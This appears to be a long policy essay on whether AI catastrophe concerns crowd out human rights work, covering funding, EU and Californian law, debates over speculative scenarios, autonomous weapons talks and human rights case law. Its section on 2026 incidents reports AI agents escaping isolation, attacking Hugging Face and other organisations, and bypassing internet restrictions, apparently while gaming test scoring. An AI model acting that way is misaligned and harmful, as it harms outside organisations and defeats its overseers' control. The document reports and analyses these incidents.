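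Some funders support both kinds of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk from AI, recommended about $8 million in 2026 through its Fairness Track. The OpenAI Foundation has separate programmes for civil society and AI safety, and its board could move money between them. These sums are small compared with the losses from the aid cuts, and the funders could as easily increase the money for human rights work as reduce it.

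The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that AI safety has taken human rights funding. But the cuts have made another kind of diversion possible. An organisation that has lost its main grant has good reason to seek money where it is plentiful, and much of the AI safety money is restricted to particular subjects. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving's call for new organisations offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, pays individuals up to $200,000 to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A human rights investigator who had lost their job might sensibly accept. The field would then lose an investigator even though no donor had moved money from human rights to AI safety. Grant totals do not show how often this happens; measuring it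 would require data on where staff went after the cuts and which projects their organisations dropped.

Even if the public can worry about future and present harms at once, a small organisation that spends staff time on one has less for the other. In *Ending U.S. International Media Assistance*, Sabet and Abbott surveyed independent media that had received American support. The median organisation lost about 40 per cent of its annual revenue, and its staff fell from sixteen to ten. If a human rights group with ten staff asked one employee to spend half her time on frontier AI, it would give up a twentieth of its working hours. The loss could be greater, since she might be the only person there who could examine a government's risk-scoring model.

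If a new grant paid for an additional specialist, work on future scenarios would take much less from work on present harms, though someone would still have to recruit and supervise the specialist. Larger organisations can also spare the time and money more easily.

### Lawmaking

Legislators have limited time, and a government may be willing to fight technology companies over only so many rules. If lawmakers dropped or weakened a protection against present harm to make room for rules about catastrophe, that would be evidence of crowding out. If both kinds of rule advanced together, that would be evidence against it.

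The EU's AI Act is a fairly good test, because work on it began before the extinction statement and finished afterwards. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. It classed certain systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so it would probably have covered the Dutch risk model. Developers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

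During the negotiations, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. The final Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering.

The final Act kept the duties on high-risk uses and expanded other protections against present harms. The 2021 proposal prohibited four practices, and the Act prohibits eight, including the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Legislators also added to the Commission's proposal a requirement that public bodies assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. Talk of extinction did not push the law's present-day concerns out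 of the text, a danger Burrell had described in June 2023.

The text of the EU AI Act cannot show what legislators would have achieved with a shorter agenda. In December 2023 negotiators had to settle rules for both large models and police facial recognition in the same talks, and the police kept substantial exceptions. Opponents of facial recognition might have won more if the talks had dealt with nothing else, but several governments wanted those exceptions for their own reasons, so the outcome might well have been the same.

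The EU's 2025 code of practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, offers a stronger case for crowding out. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The final code requires companies that sign its safety chapter to treat four risks as systemic in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they have more discretion over whether to treat discrimination as systemic. One can defend this as a division of labour, since discrimination often depends on how someone uses a model and the rules for high-risk uses cover that, but the strength of this defence depends on how well those rules work in practice.

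The timetable matters for the same reason. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before those on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, saying that technical standards were late and companies needed simpler rules. The postponement left people affected by high-risk systems waiting longer for protection. Industry pressure explains this delay better than fear of extinction does.

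California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, at first seems a clearer case. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so it does not help a person wrongly refused a benefit.

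But California was regulating present harms at the same time. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state's rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect the same month. He did veto SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated decisions about workers, saying it was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools.

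A year before that veto, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier bill, and signed several laws against deepfakes. This makes it less likely that the frontier law had used up his willingness to regulate. Both kinds of regulation have failed in California when they would have placed heavy demands on companies, which suggests that industry opposition matters more than rivalry between the two causes.

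Neither statute shows that rules about catastrophe crowded out rules about present harm, although the EU's code of practice gives that claim some support. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North can overlook suffering already happening elsewhere when they frame AI as an existential risk. A Kenyan harmed by online disinformation has no claim under California law. Two rich jurisdictions are also a narrow sample, and international negotiators or governments with fewer officials may not regulate both kinds of harm as these legislatures did.

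### The reply from shared causes

Some defenders of work on future risk say that the two kinds of harm have the same causes, so addressing those causes would reduce both. Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, identify two such causes in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). One is that developers do not know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended. They cite an American health system that used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of need, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. A far more capable AI system that pursued the wrong measure could do far more damage.

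The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Companies gain by releasing products before checking them properly, and they decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to lead organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI. Secrecy makes this worse because it keeps outsiders from seeing problems and correcting them.

They also cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which only partly fits their account. Haste and secrecy contributed, but the ordinary benefit rules caused most of the harm, and those rules would still have applied if the model had been perfectly reliable.

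Even where present and future harms have the same causes, a remedy may address only one kind of harm. Brauner and Chan propose that governments monitor large concentrations of computing power, which could reveal a frontier training run but would not have found the Dutch model. They also want meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, which would require more than the Dutch system had, since its human reviewers could not see the reasons for a score. Of their proposals, independent audits would best address both kinds of harm. An auditor with access to the Dutch model's risk factors could have found that citizenship was one of them, and an auditor inside an AI company could look for signs that a model evades control.

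People who doubt that AI poses an existential risk can also accept that present harms and future catastrophe share causes. Noema's sceptical essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests that a focus on present concerns could also reduce longer-term risks. If that is right, a human rights organisation might help to prevent a catastrophe by demanding audits of welfare algorithms, without studying superintelligence. This would be much less effective if the auditors had no authority over frontier laboratories or did not know what to look for there.

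## Whether scenarios are a sound basis for action

An auditor inside a frontier laboratory has to rely partly on scenarios to understand what could go wrong there. A scenario describes how a possible future might come about, for example how a model might evade its developers and keep running after they tried to shut it down. Many human rights researchers and humanities scholars distrust scenarios, and would distrust them even if they took no attention or money from anything else.

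### Four objections to speculation

In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a habit he saw among ethicists debating nanotechnology. They would begin by saying that if scientists one day built a certain device, it would raise a certain moral problem. They would then drop the "if" and discuss what society should do about the problem, treating an improbable future as a present emergency.

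Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company builds a machine more intelligent than any person, the machine deceives its developers, it copies itself to other computers, and nobody can then stop it. A reader may worry about the unstoppable machine and forget that four things had to happen first. If each had a one in two chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. A one in sixteen chance could still justify precautions, but a writer who has lost track of the conditions will treat the outcome as almost certain.

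In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel described another problem, which he called "criti-hype". Critics take a company's boasts about its product at face value and turn them into warnings, which advertises the product. Shoshana Zuboff's warnings about targeted advertising are a common example. She wrote in 2020 that companies were controlling people remotely, though research suggests such advertising has modest effects, if any. A human rights organisation that warned of a chatbot able to bring down governments might help the chatbot's maker attract investors.

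AI companies can also use such warnings to ask for favourable rules. In the conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) observes that leading companies call advanced AI dangerous and then argue that only prominent companies with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. He thinks this would give them even more power and less accountability. However, a warning is hype only if the product cannot do what the warning describes, and deciding that requires evidence about the product, not just suspicion of the company's motives.

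Forecasts can also make political choices look inevitable. A prediction that machines will outperform people by a certain year resembles a weather forecast, but the outcome depends on what investors fund and what governments allow. Grba complains that scholars of existential risk often dismiss proposals to stop or abandon a technology as infeasible. He fears that people who accept such predictions uncritically will help bring them about. Treating an outcome as inevitable is a particular problem for human rights organisations, because they cannot hold anyone responsible for an event that nobody could have prevented. But the objection does not apply to those who fear a catastrophe and call for a moratorium on frontier AI, since they evidently believe that governments could stop it.

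The remaining objection is that forecasts of catastrophe cannot be checked, as Burrell pointed out. An investigator who alleges a violation can be shown to be wrong, because the facts are on record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for instance, it was possible to check whether the tax authorities had sent a family a letter. Grba adds that a machine more intelligent than people would be unprecedented, so forecasters have no similar events to check their estimates against. Researchers also do not agree on a definition of intelligence that would let them measure how close such a machine is.

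Predictions about future AI that cannot yet be tested are a serious problem for an organisation whose influence depends on being right about facts. Claims about how existing systems behave are less of a problem because researchers can test them. For example, researchers can test whether a model breaks its instructions when doing so earns a higher score, but they cannot yet test whether AI will destroy humanity.

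Grba combines these objections with sharp criticism of the forecasters, and his argument is stronger against some of them than others. He writes that software built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but safety researchers mostly worry that a system might seek access or resources because they help it achieve the goal it already has. Grba has more respect for a version of this worry that he finds in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He accepts that engineers might entrust critical tasks to systems they cannot adequately control, but objects that Russell ignores how recklessly institutions already deploy flawed systems.

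In a note, Grba also exempts AI safety research from his critique, describing it as work on the present problems of designing and controlling reliable systems. His targets are the study of existential risk and effective altruism. Safety research and the study of existential risk overlap more than this suggests, but without the exemption, readers could take the paper as a reason to ignore safety research altogether. He wants people from many disciplines and social groups to examine speculative claims before they influence policy, rather than stop discussing them. Human rights organisations could only take part in this by reading the scenarios.

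### Lazar's defence of looking ahead

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, answered objections of this kind in April 2025 by defending anticipatory ethics, which means identifying the moral problems of a new technology early enough to change its design or use. He accepts that much speculation about AI has been poor, citing claims that a superintelligent machine would end human life regardless of the society around it, and that synthetic text and images would destroy democracy by themselves.

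Lazar argues that looking ahead is most useful when a technology is advancing quickly, discoveries may soon reach the public, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence them. He thinks AI meets all four conditions. He concedes that the second is contentious, since new technologies often spread slowly, but points out that a software company can deliver a new model to enormous numbers of users through an update. If serious harm could spread before anyone had a remedy, waiting for victims before acting would be a poor policy.

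Lazar's main evidence is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that machine learning could treat disadvantaged groups unfairly, developers corrected some systems, and he thinks the resulting harm was smaller than people familiar with the research might have feared. The example supports him less than he suggests. Some of the best-known studies he cites tested commercial products that were already on sale, so the researchers were documenting existing problems early more than speculating about future ones. The warnings also did not stop the Dutch tax authorities from scoring applicants on citizenship, and nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without them.

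He then narrows the aim of anticipatory ethics. Philosophers are no better than anyone else at predicting the future, so they should ask what dangers and opportunities would arise, given today's institutions, if AI systems gained certain plausible new abilities. The answer is useful even if the systems never gain those abilities, as long as people remember that it is conditional.

To keep the conditions plausible, Lazar proposes staying within a "technological horizon", the range of possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI systems and society. Both kinds of knowledge limit speculation. Someone who imagines a machine unlike any existing one can give it any power at all, and can influence its design only by stopping AI research. Imagining a society unlike the present one requires predicting its laws, economy and politics before saying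 anything about the machine's effects.

Within the horizon, the method is to look for features of a technology that would make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. Lazar's example is the AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out long tasks without constant supervision. A few large companies already control the platforms on which people shop, work and communicate. If those companies also supplied their users' agents, they would probably gain still more power. Lazar presents this as a tendency rather than a certainty, and a regulator could act on the warning by making it easy for users to choose an agent from another company.

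The question for human rights organisations is whether transformative AI lies within this horizon. Lazar defines it as AI that would bring rapid, radical change to nearly every sector of society and have unprecedented abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He thinks that speculating beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, because it seldom gives grounds for any particular action and better evidence will probably make it redundant. But he suspects that transformative AI is within the horizon, because he sees a non-trivial chance that someone will build it in the next ten years. If so, it will probably resemble existing systems in its basic design, the companies now at the frontier will probably build it, and it will arrive in a society much like today's.

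Lazar reduces the matter to two questions. The first is whether transformative AI will come from systems similar in the relevant ways to present ones, and the second is whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when that happens. He argues that someone who answers yes to both has reason to start work, while someone who answers no should regard the work as neither feasible nor urgent. He accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

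He also describes three ways of doing the work, from the most cautious to the most ambitious:

- Take a company's stated vision and examine it on its own terms. A laboratory that promises a safe superintelligence, for example, should be able to explain how the public would control it.
- Show which assumptions behind present institutions would fail. Much political theory assumes that people have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another, which might no longer hold if machines could do far more than any person.
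- Construct a moral or political theory for a world that has transformative AI. Lazar thinks such a theory should explain how society would get there from its present state, and should not merely picture the result.

The first two suit human rights organisations best. Asking a company to account for its own promises is close to what they already do, and a lawyer who knows which protections depend on human officials can identify which would weaken if machines replaced those officials.

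Lazar's defence answers Nordmann's objection well, because an analysis that states its conditions throughout does not start treating a possibility as a fact. Such an analysis also avoids treating the future as inevitable, because it looks for points where people can intervene. The defence only partly solves the problem of proof, since researchers can test whether a present system has the feature that worries them, but not what that feature would do in a system that does not exist.

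Lazar is too quick to dismiss criti-hype. He argues that conditional claims about the consequences of an ability cannot plausibly contribute to hype. But an organisation that publishes ten reports on superintelligence implies that the subject deserves that much attention, however carefully each report states its conditions. Journalists may also leave the conditions out of their headlines. His better reply is that an accurate description of a very powerful technology may simply sound like hype. An organisation can use that reply only if it has evidence about AI's abilities from sources other than AI companies.

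Another difficulty is that the idea of the horizon relies on holding society relatively fixed, whereas transformative AI would, by definition, change nearly all of it. Lazar acknowledges that when a technology affects everything, holding the rest of the world constant may be the greater risk. The method is therefore most reliable for the years before transformative AI arrives and the period just after. It is much less reliable for permanent outcomes such as extinction, which existential risk researchers care about most.

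### What has moved from scenario to record

Grba's conference paper and Lazar's essay both date from 2025. In 2026 several AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set and harmed organisations that had no part in the work.

The largest known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they should have been isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

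Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run. Türk drew on this kind of behaviour in his speech on existential risk.

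In the weaker sense of "loss of control", a system does something its operators have forbidden and they fail to prevent it. The incidents show that this happens, that it can harm outsiders, and that the operators may not notice for days. They do not show loss of control in the stronger sense, in which people cannot get it back. OpenAI contained its agents once it had identified them, and the affected companies could still stop their training runs and change their safeguards.

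The setting also limits what this evidence can show. Developers had asked some of these agents to break into computer systems, and the agents attacked the wrong ones, which is different from an agent that starts hacking during an unrelated task such as bookkeeping. Some of the environments meant to contain the agents were faulty. METR's finding about the Hugging Face agents fits specification gaming and gives no sign of a settled plan to escape human control. But even without such a plan, a far more capable agent could do great damage in pursuit of a score if it had enough access and its operators noticed too late.

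The incidents weaken the claim that nobody can check safety researchers' warnings, since some systems trained for high scores have now broken rules to get them. The incidents do not confirm the later steps in the argument, so Nordmann's warning still applies to anyone who reasons from a breached website to human extinction. Human rights organisations now have something to investigate, because the Hugging Face attack has a victim, a date, records of what the agents did and a company that had a duty to prevent it.

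Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive still differ widely. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a panel of AI experts who were asked about a demanding form of AGI, one that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that such AGI exists and, assuming it does agree, a midpoint estimate of 2050 for when. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site that defines general AI differently, the combined estimate of about 1,900 people in July 2026 was that the first such system would arrive in October 2032.

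Neither figure is an estimate of catastrophe, and the different definitions explain some of the 18-year gap. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Someone whose median is 2050 may still see a real chance of arrival within ten years, so even the later date does not settle Lazar's question against early work. The forecasts are a reason to prepare for more than one date, and they give little support for confidence that transformative AI is either imminent or safely distant.

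### A test case: autonomous weapons

Human rights organisations have acted on a technological scenario before. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report on weapons that would choose and attack targets without human approval. Fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and the report cited predictions that they might be 20 to 30 years away. It recommended that states ban them in advance.

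The report largely avoided the faults that critics find in speculation. It disputed the makers' claims about their machines, arguing that the machines would be bad at what the law requires, such as telling a civilian from a fighter or judging whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. It also asked who would be responsible for an unlawful killing if no person had decided on it. It treated the weapons as something governments could still refuse to build.

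In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Later that year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss the subject, and they held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

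The talks then moved slowly. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that a review conference in 2021 failed to agree on a ban because Russia, the United States and others opposed it. The conference did recognise principles from 2019, under which international law applies to these weapons and people remain responsible for their use. In 2023 states agreed to work until 2026 on the possible elements of an instrument, but did not agree to negotiate one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. A UN General Assembly resolution also opened informal talks in New York, held in 2025, which no single state could block. Stop Killer Robots thought the Geneva talks neglected human rights and ethics, and welcomed the chance to discuss them in New York.

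Meanwhile, support for a treaty was growing. By November 2025, 46 states had called the draft text in Geneva a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* WILPF, a women's peace organisation, recorded that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. But ThePrint reported that the chair of the talks already thought states would miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement.

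The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The consensus followed concessions to American and Russian delegates, who spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cited in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

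### The November 2026 conference

The next review conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

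Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it had become a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might not be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, an organisation that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats cited by RBC-Ukraine accused Russia of deliberate delay but said the American delegation had looked for a consensus.

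States now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed merely to talk for a fourteenth year, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. His institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, is an AI safety organisation, but on this subject it was asking for much the same thing as human rights groups.

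### What acting early achieved

The campaign's clearest gain was that governments began discussing autonomous weapons early, within about a year of *Losing Humanity*, when the weapons were still largely hypothetical. By 2026 they had a shared vocabulary and a draft text, and a large majority favoured negotiating. It is hard to say how much of this the campaign caused, because UN experts and the ICRC were also pressing the issue. But a group that began work only after the first attacks would have had to develop the vocabulary and text and build that support during an arms race.

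Acting early did not produce a treaty or keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as already a reality, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites their deployment in Ukraine. The extent of their use is uncertain, and public information often does not show how far a person was involved in a particular attack. Activists cited by the Associated Press say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. If the activists are right, the weapons arrived sooner than the predictions in *Losing Humanity* suggested.

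Military advantage and the consensus rule explain the campaign's failure better than a lack of documented victims. States banned landmines and cluster munitions after those weapons had injured a great many people, but by November 2026 this campaign could also point to weapons in use, and the same governments still refused. The campaign had recognised the problem with the consensus rule by 2021. Stern reports that it called the Geneva conference a dead end and suggested that willing states reach an agreement first and then put pressure on the rest, as had largely worked for landmines. UNA-UK drew the same comparison. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November 2026 that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine.

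A treaty among willing states would not bind Russia or the United States, though it might make the weapons less acceptable. Its members could also withdraw, as several European countries withdrew from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

Acting early has worked at least once in the same forum. In 1995 the convention's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. Those lasers were a narrow class of weapon that most armies could do without. Autonomous weapons are likely to offer a much larger advantage, and frontier AI may offer an even larger one, in commerce as well as in war. Acting early therefore seems to help most when powerful states do not yet have much to lose.

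### A defined weapon and a general technology

Campaigners against autonomous weapons could say fairly precisely what they opposed. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, regardless of its appearance or whether it uses AI. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition if a person makes those decisions. Stop Killer Robots could therefore propose banning weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restricting others. Campaigners could also build on the laws of war, which already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to protect civilians.

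Frontier AI has no single function of this kind. The same model may help a doctor, write software and assist a criminal, so a ban on the model would stop all three. Its developers are mostly private companies, and the damage may occur during a test, before anyone has put the model to use. Stern noted in 2021 that even for weapons, states were unsure how far restrictions should reach, because AI has both military and civilian uses.

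Human rights organisations could reduce this difficulty by focusing on a particular behaviour or use, as the weapons campaign did. An agent that enters another organisation's computers without permission is much easier to define than a superintelligence, and the incidents of 2026 are examples. But while a government that bans a weapon can order its army not to buy or use it, a company cannot rely on ordering a model never to break into computers, because the models in those incidents broke limits their developers had already set. A ban on the behaviour would have to apply to the company's own decisions, for instance by forbidding it to train or release an agent until it has shown that its safeguards work.

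## How human rights law treats harm that has not yet happened

Human rights law can support a government rule that makes laboratories prove their safeguards before training an agent, even though no one has yet been harmed. But most human rights law deals with harm after it happens. A typical case, like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, has a victim, an act or omission that violated one of the victim's rights, a state or company with a duty to prevent it, and a remedy such as compensation.

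A human rights case usually needs a victim, a violation, a responsible party and a remedy, and a future catastrophe may have none of them. Nobody can name the victims, some of whom may not have been born, and nobody has violated their rights yet. Responsibility might lie with the laboratory that built a model, the government that allowed its release and the power company that connected it to the grid, and each could blame the others. Compensation would be impossible if everyone died.

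Lesser disasters fit the usual form of a legal case better. If an AI agent cut off a city's electricity and hospital patients died, their relatives could sue. But a judgment years later would not help the patients, so what the law requires of governments and companies beforehand matters more.

### The duty to protect life

The fullest statement of that duty is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. In it, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights set out how they read the treaty's right to life. States must adopt appropriate laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private persons and companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. But it only has to take reasonable steps that do not burden it disproportionately, so a death does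 not by itself prove a breach.

Parts of the comment come close to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The committee wants states to prepare, where necessary, for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. It also says they must keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups, which is relevant to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The committee goes further on autonomous weapons, saying that states should not develop and operate them unless it is established that their use complies with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon, and the comment has no such rule for civilian AI.

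A state must also take measures to ensure that companies based on its territory respect the right to life of people abroad, where the companies' activities directly and foreseeably affect that right. On this reading, a country that hosts a frontier laboratory has duties to people in countries without one. The argument is weakest against China and the United States, the two states that matter most. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but has long denied that it applies outside American territory. Lawyers give weight to the committee's general comments, but the comments are not binding in themselves.

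The amount of evidence needed to make a threat foreseeable depends on the kind of threat. The strictest test comes from *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, a 1998 European Court of Human Rights judgment about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, shot and wounded him, and killed his father. The court held that a state fails in its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals" and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family pointed to several missed opportunities, such as searching the teacher's home or having him detained under mental health law. They lost because the court found no decisive stage at which the police knew or ought to have known that the family's lives were at such risk. *Failure to remove claims* (2022), a note by English barristers at Deka Chambers, quotes a senior judge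 who said the test requires "a very high degree of risk".

A warning that AI might one day kill many people would fail this test. It doesn't identify particular victims, the danger is not immediate, and it is hard to say which step by which official would have prevented the deaths. But *Osman* concerned the police and a particular criminal, and the court has been less strict about dangerous activities that a state is supposed to regulate.

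In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and 39 people in the neighbouring slum died. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas nearly two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, although nobody could have known which residents would die. The UN Human Rights Committee cites the case in its passage on industrial accidents. A frontier laboratory is more like the rubbish tip than the teacher, because the danger comes from an activity that the state can inspect and license. The comparison works best where someone has given the authorities a specific warning, as the experts did in Istanbul, and a general statement that AI could cause extinction is much less specific than theirs.

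Better evidence might not settle such a case. *Fault knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, an article on the European court's case law, argues that judges decide what a state "ought to have known" partly by considering how heavy a burden the duty would impose and whether the state's failure caused the harm. If that is right, a court might more readily hold a state responsible for failing to require incident reports, a lighter burden, than for failing to stop a training run.

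### What the climate cases changed

Climate change raises many of the same legal difficulties as a future AI catastrophe. Most of the harm has not yet happened, nearly everyone contributes to it, and few people can prove that one government's conduct will injure them. Courts have nevertheless applied human rights law to climate change.

The leading European case is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. An association of older Swiss women and four individual women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves put them at particular risk. The government replied that Switzerland produced only about 0.1 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. It also argued that democratic institutions should decide climate policy, and that the women had not shown a sufficient link between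 Switzerland's omissions and any harm to them.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in April 2024. It found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, and unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied access to justice (*Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024). States now have to adopt rules designed to prevent severe and foreseeable climate harm, with targets and dates, but may choose how to meet the targets. Switzerland had missed its 2020 target and had no national carbon budget, meaning a limit on its total remaining emissions.

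The European Court of Human Rights still required individual applicants to be victims, and the four women failed because none had shown that she was exposed to climate change intensely enough to need individual protection. But the association succeeded without having to show that any of its members would have qualified alone. The court's reasons included the importance of collective action and of sharing burdens fairly between generations. An organisation can therefore bring a case about a danger even if no individual can prove that it especially affects her.

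A human rights group would probably struggle to use the same route against a state that neglects frontier AI. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned toxic waste dumped in the Campania region, the court refused to give associations the same standing, saying that the broader rule rested on the special features of climate change. Critics find this inconsistent, since pollution can also cross borders and last for generations. Dangers from AI could do so too, but if people living near poisoned land could not rely on the exception, a group worried about future models has little reason to expect that it could.

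Judge Tim Eicke, the sole dissenter in the Swiss case, thought that the majority had created a right that is not in the European Convention on Human Rights, and that elected bodies should make climate policy. His objection would be stronger in a case about AI. The majority could refer to the Paris Agreement, in which states had accepted a temperature goal. States have accepted no comparable goal for AI, so a court would have to invent a standard or borrow one from a company. Even with a standard, a ruling does not guarantee action. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament responded to the judgment by declaring that the country was already doing enough.

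In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. It held unanimously that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a climate treaty, requires them to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This duty includes regulating private companies. A state that breaches it may have to make reparation, and cannot escape responsibility just because other states also contributed to the harm. The opinion is not binding, but national courts and negotiators take the court's reading of the law seriously.

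The court said that the seriousness of a risk depends on how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how great it would be. It also endorsed the precautionary approach, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delay when the damage could be serious or irreversible. Safety researchers argue similarly about AI. The duty the court described protects the environment and does not automatically extend to software. But it grew out of an older rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights, and that rule applies whatever causes the harm. If an AI agent trained in one country attacked hospitals in another, the second country could invoke the older rule.

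### Evidence on climate and evidence on AI

In both climate cases, the judges could rely on scientific findings that the parties largely accepted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses thousands of studies, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The Swiss government disputed how much Switzerland had to do, not whether warming was real or urgent.

The parties to that dispute could argue it with numbers. Experts for the Swiss women calculated that, from January 2022, the country had 381 million tonnes of emissions left if it was to do its part in limiting warming to 1.5°C. On current plans, it would use these up between 2030 and 2033. To stay within the budget, it would have to reach net zero by 2040, ten years before the official date. The method was open to challenge because it depends on a judgement about Switzerland's fair share of the world's remaining emissions.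 Still, a judge could see the size of the gap between what the country had promised and what it was doing.

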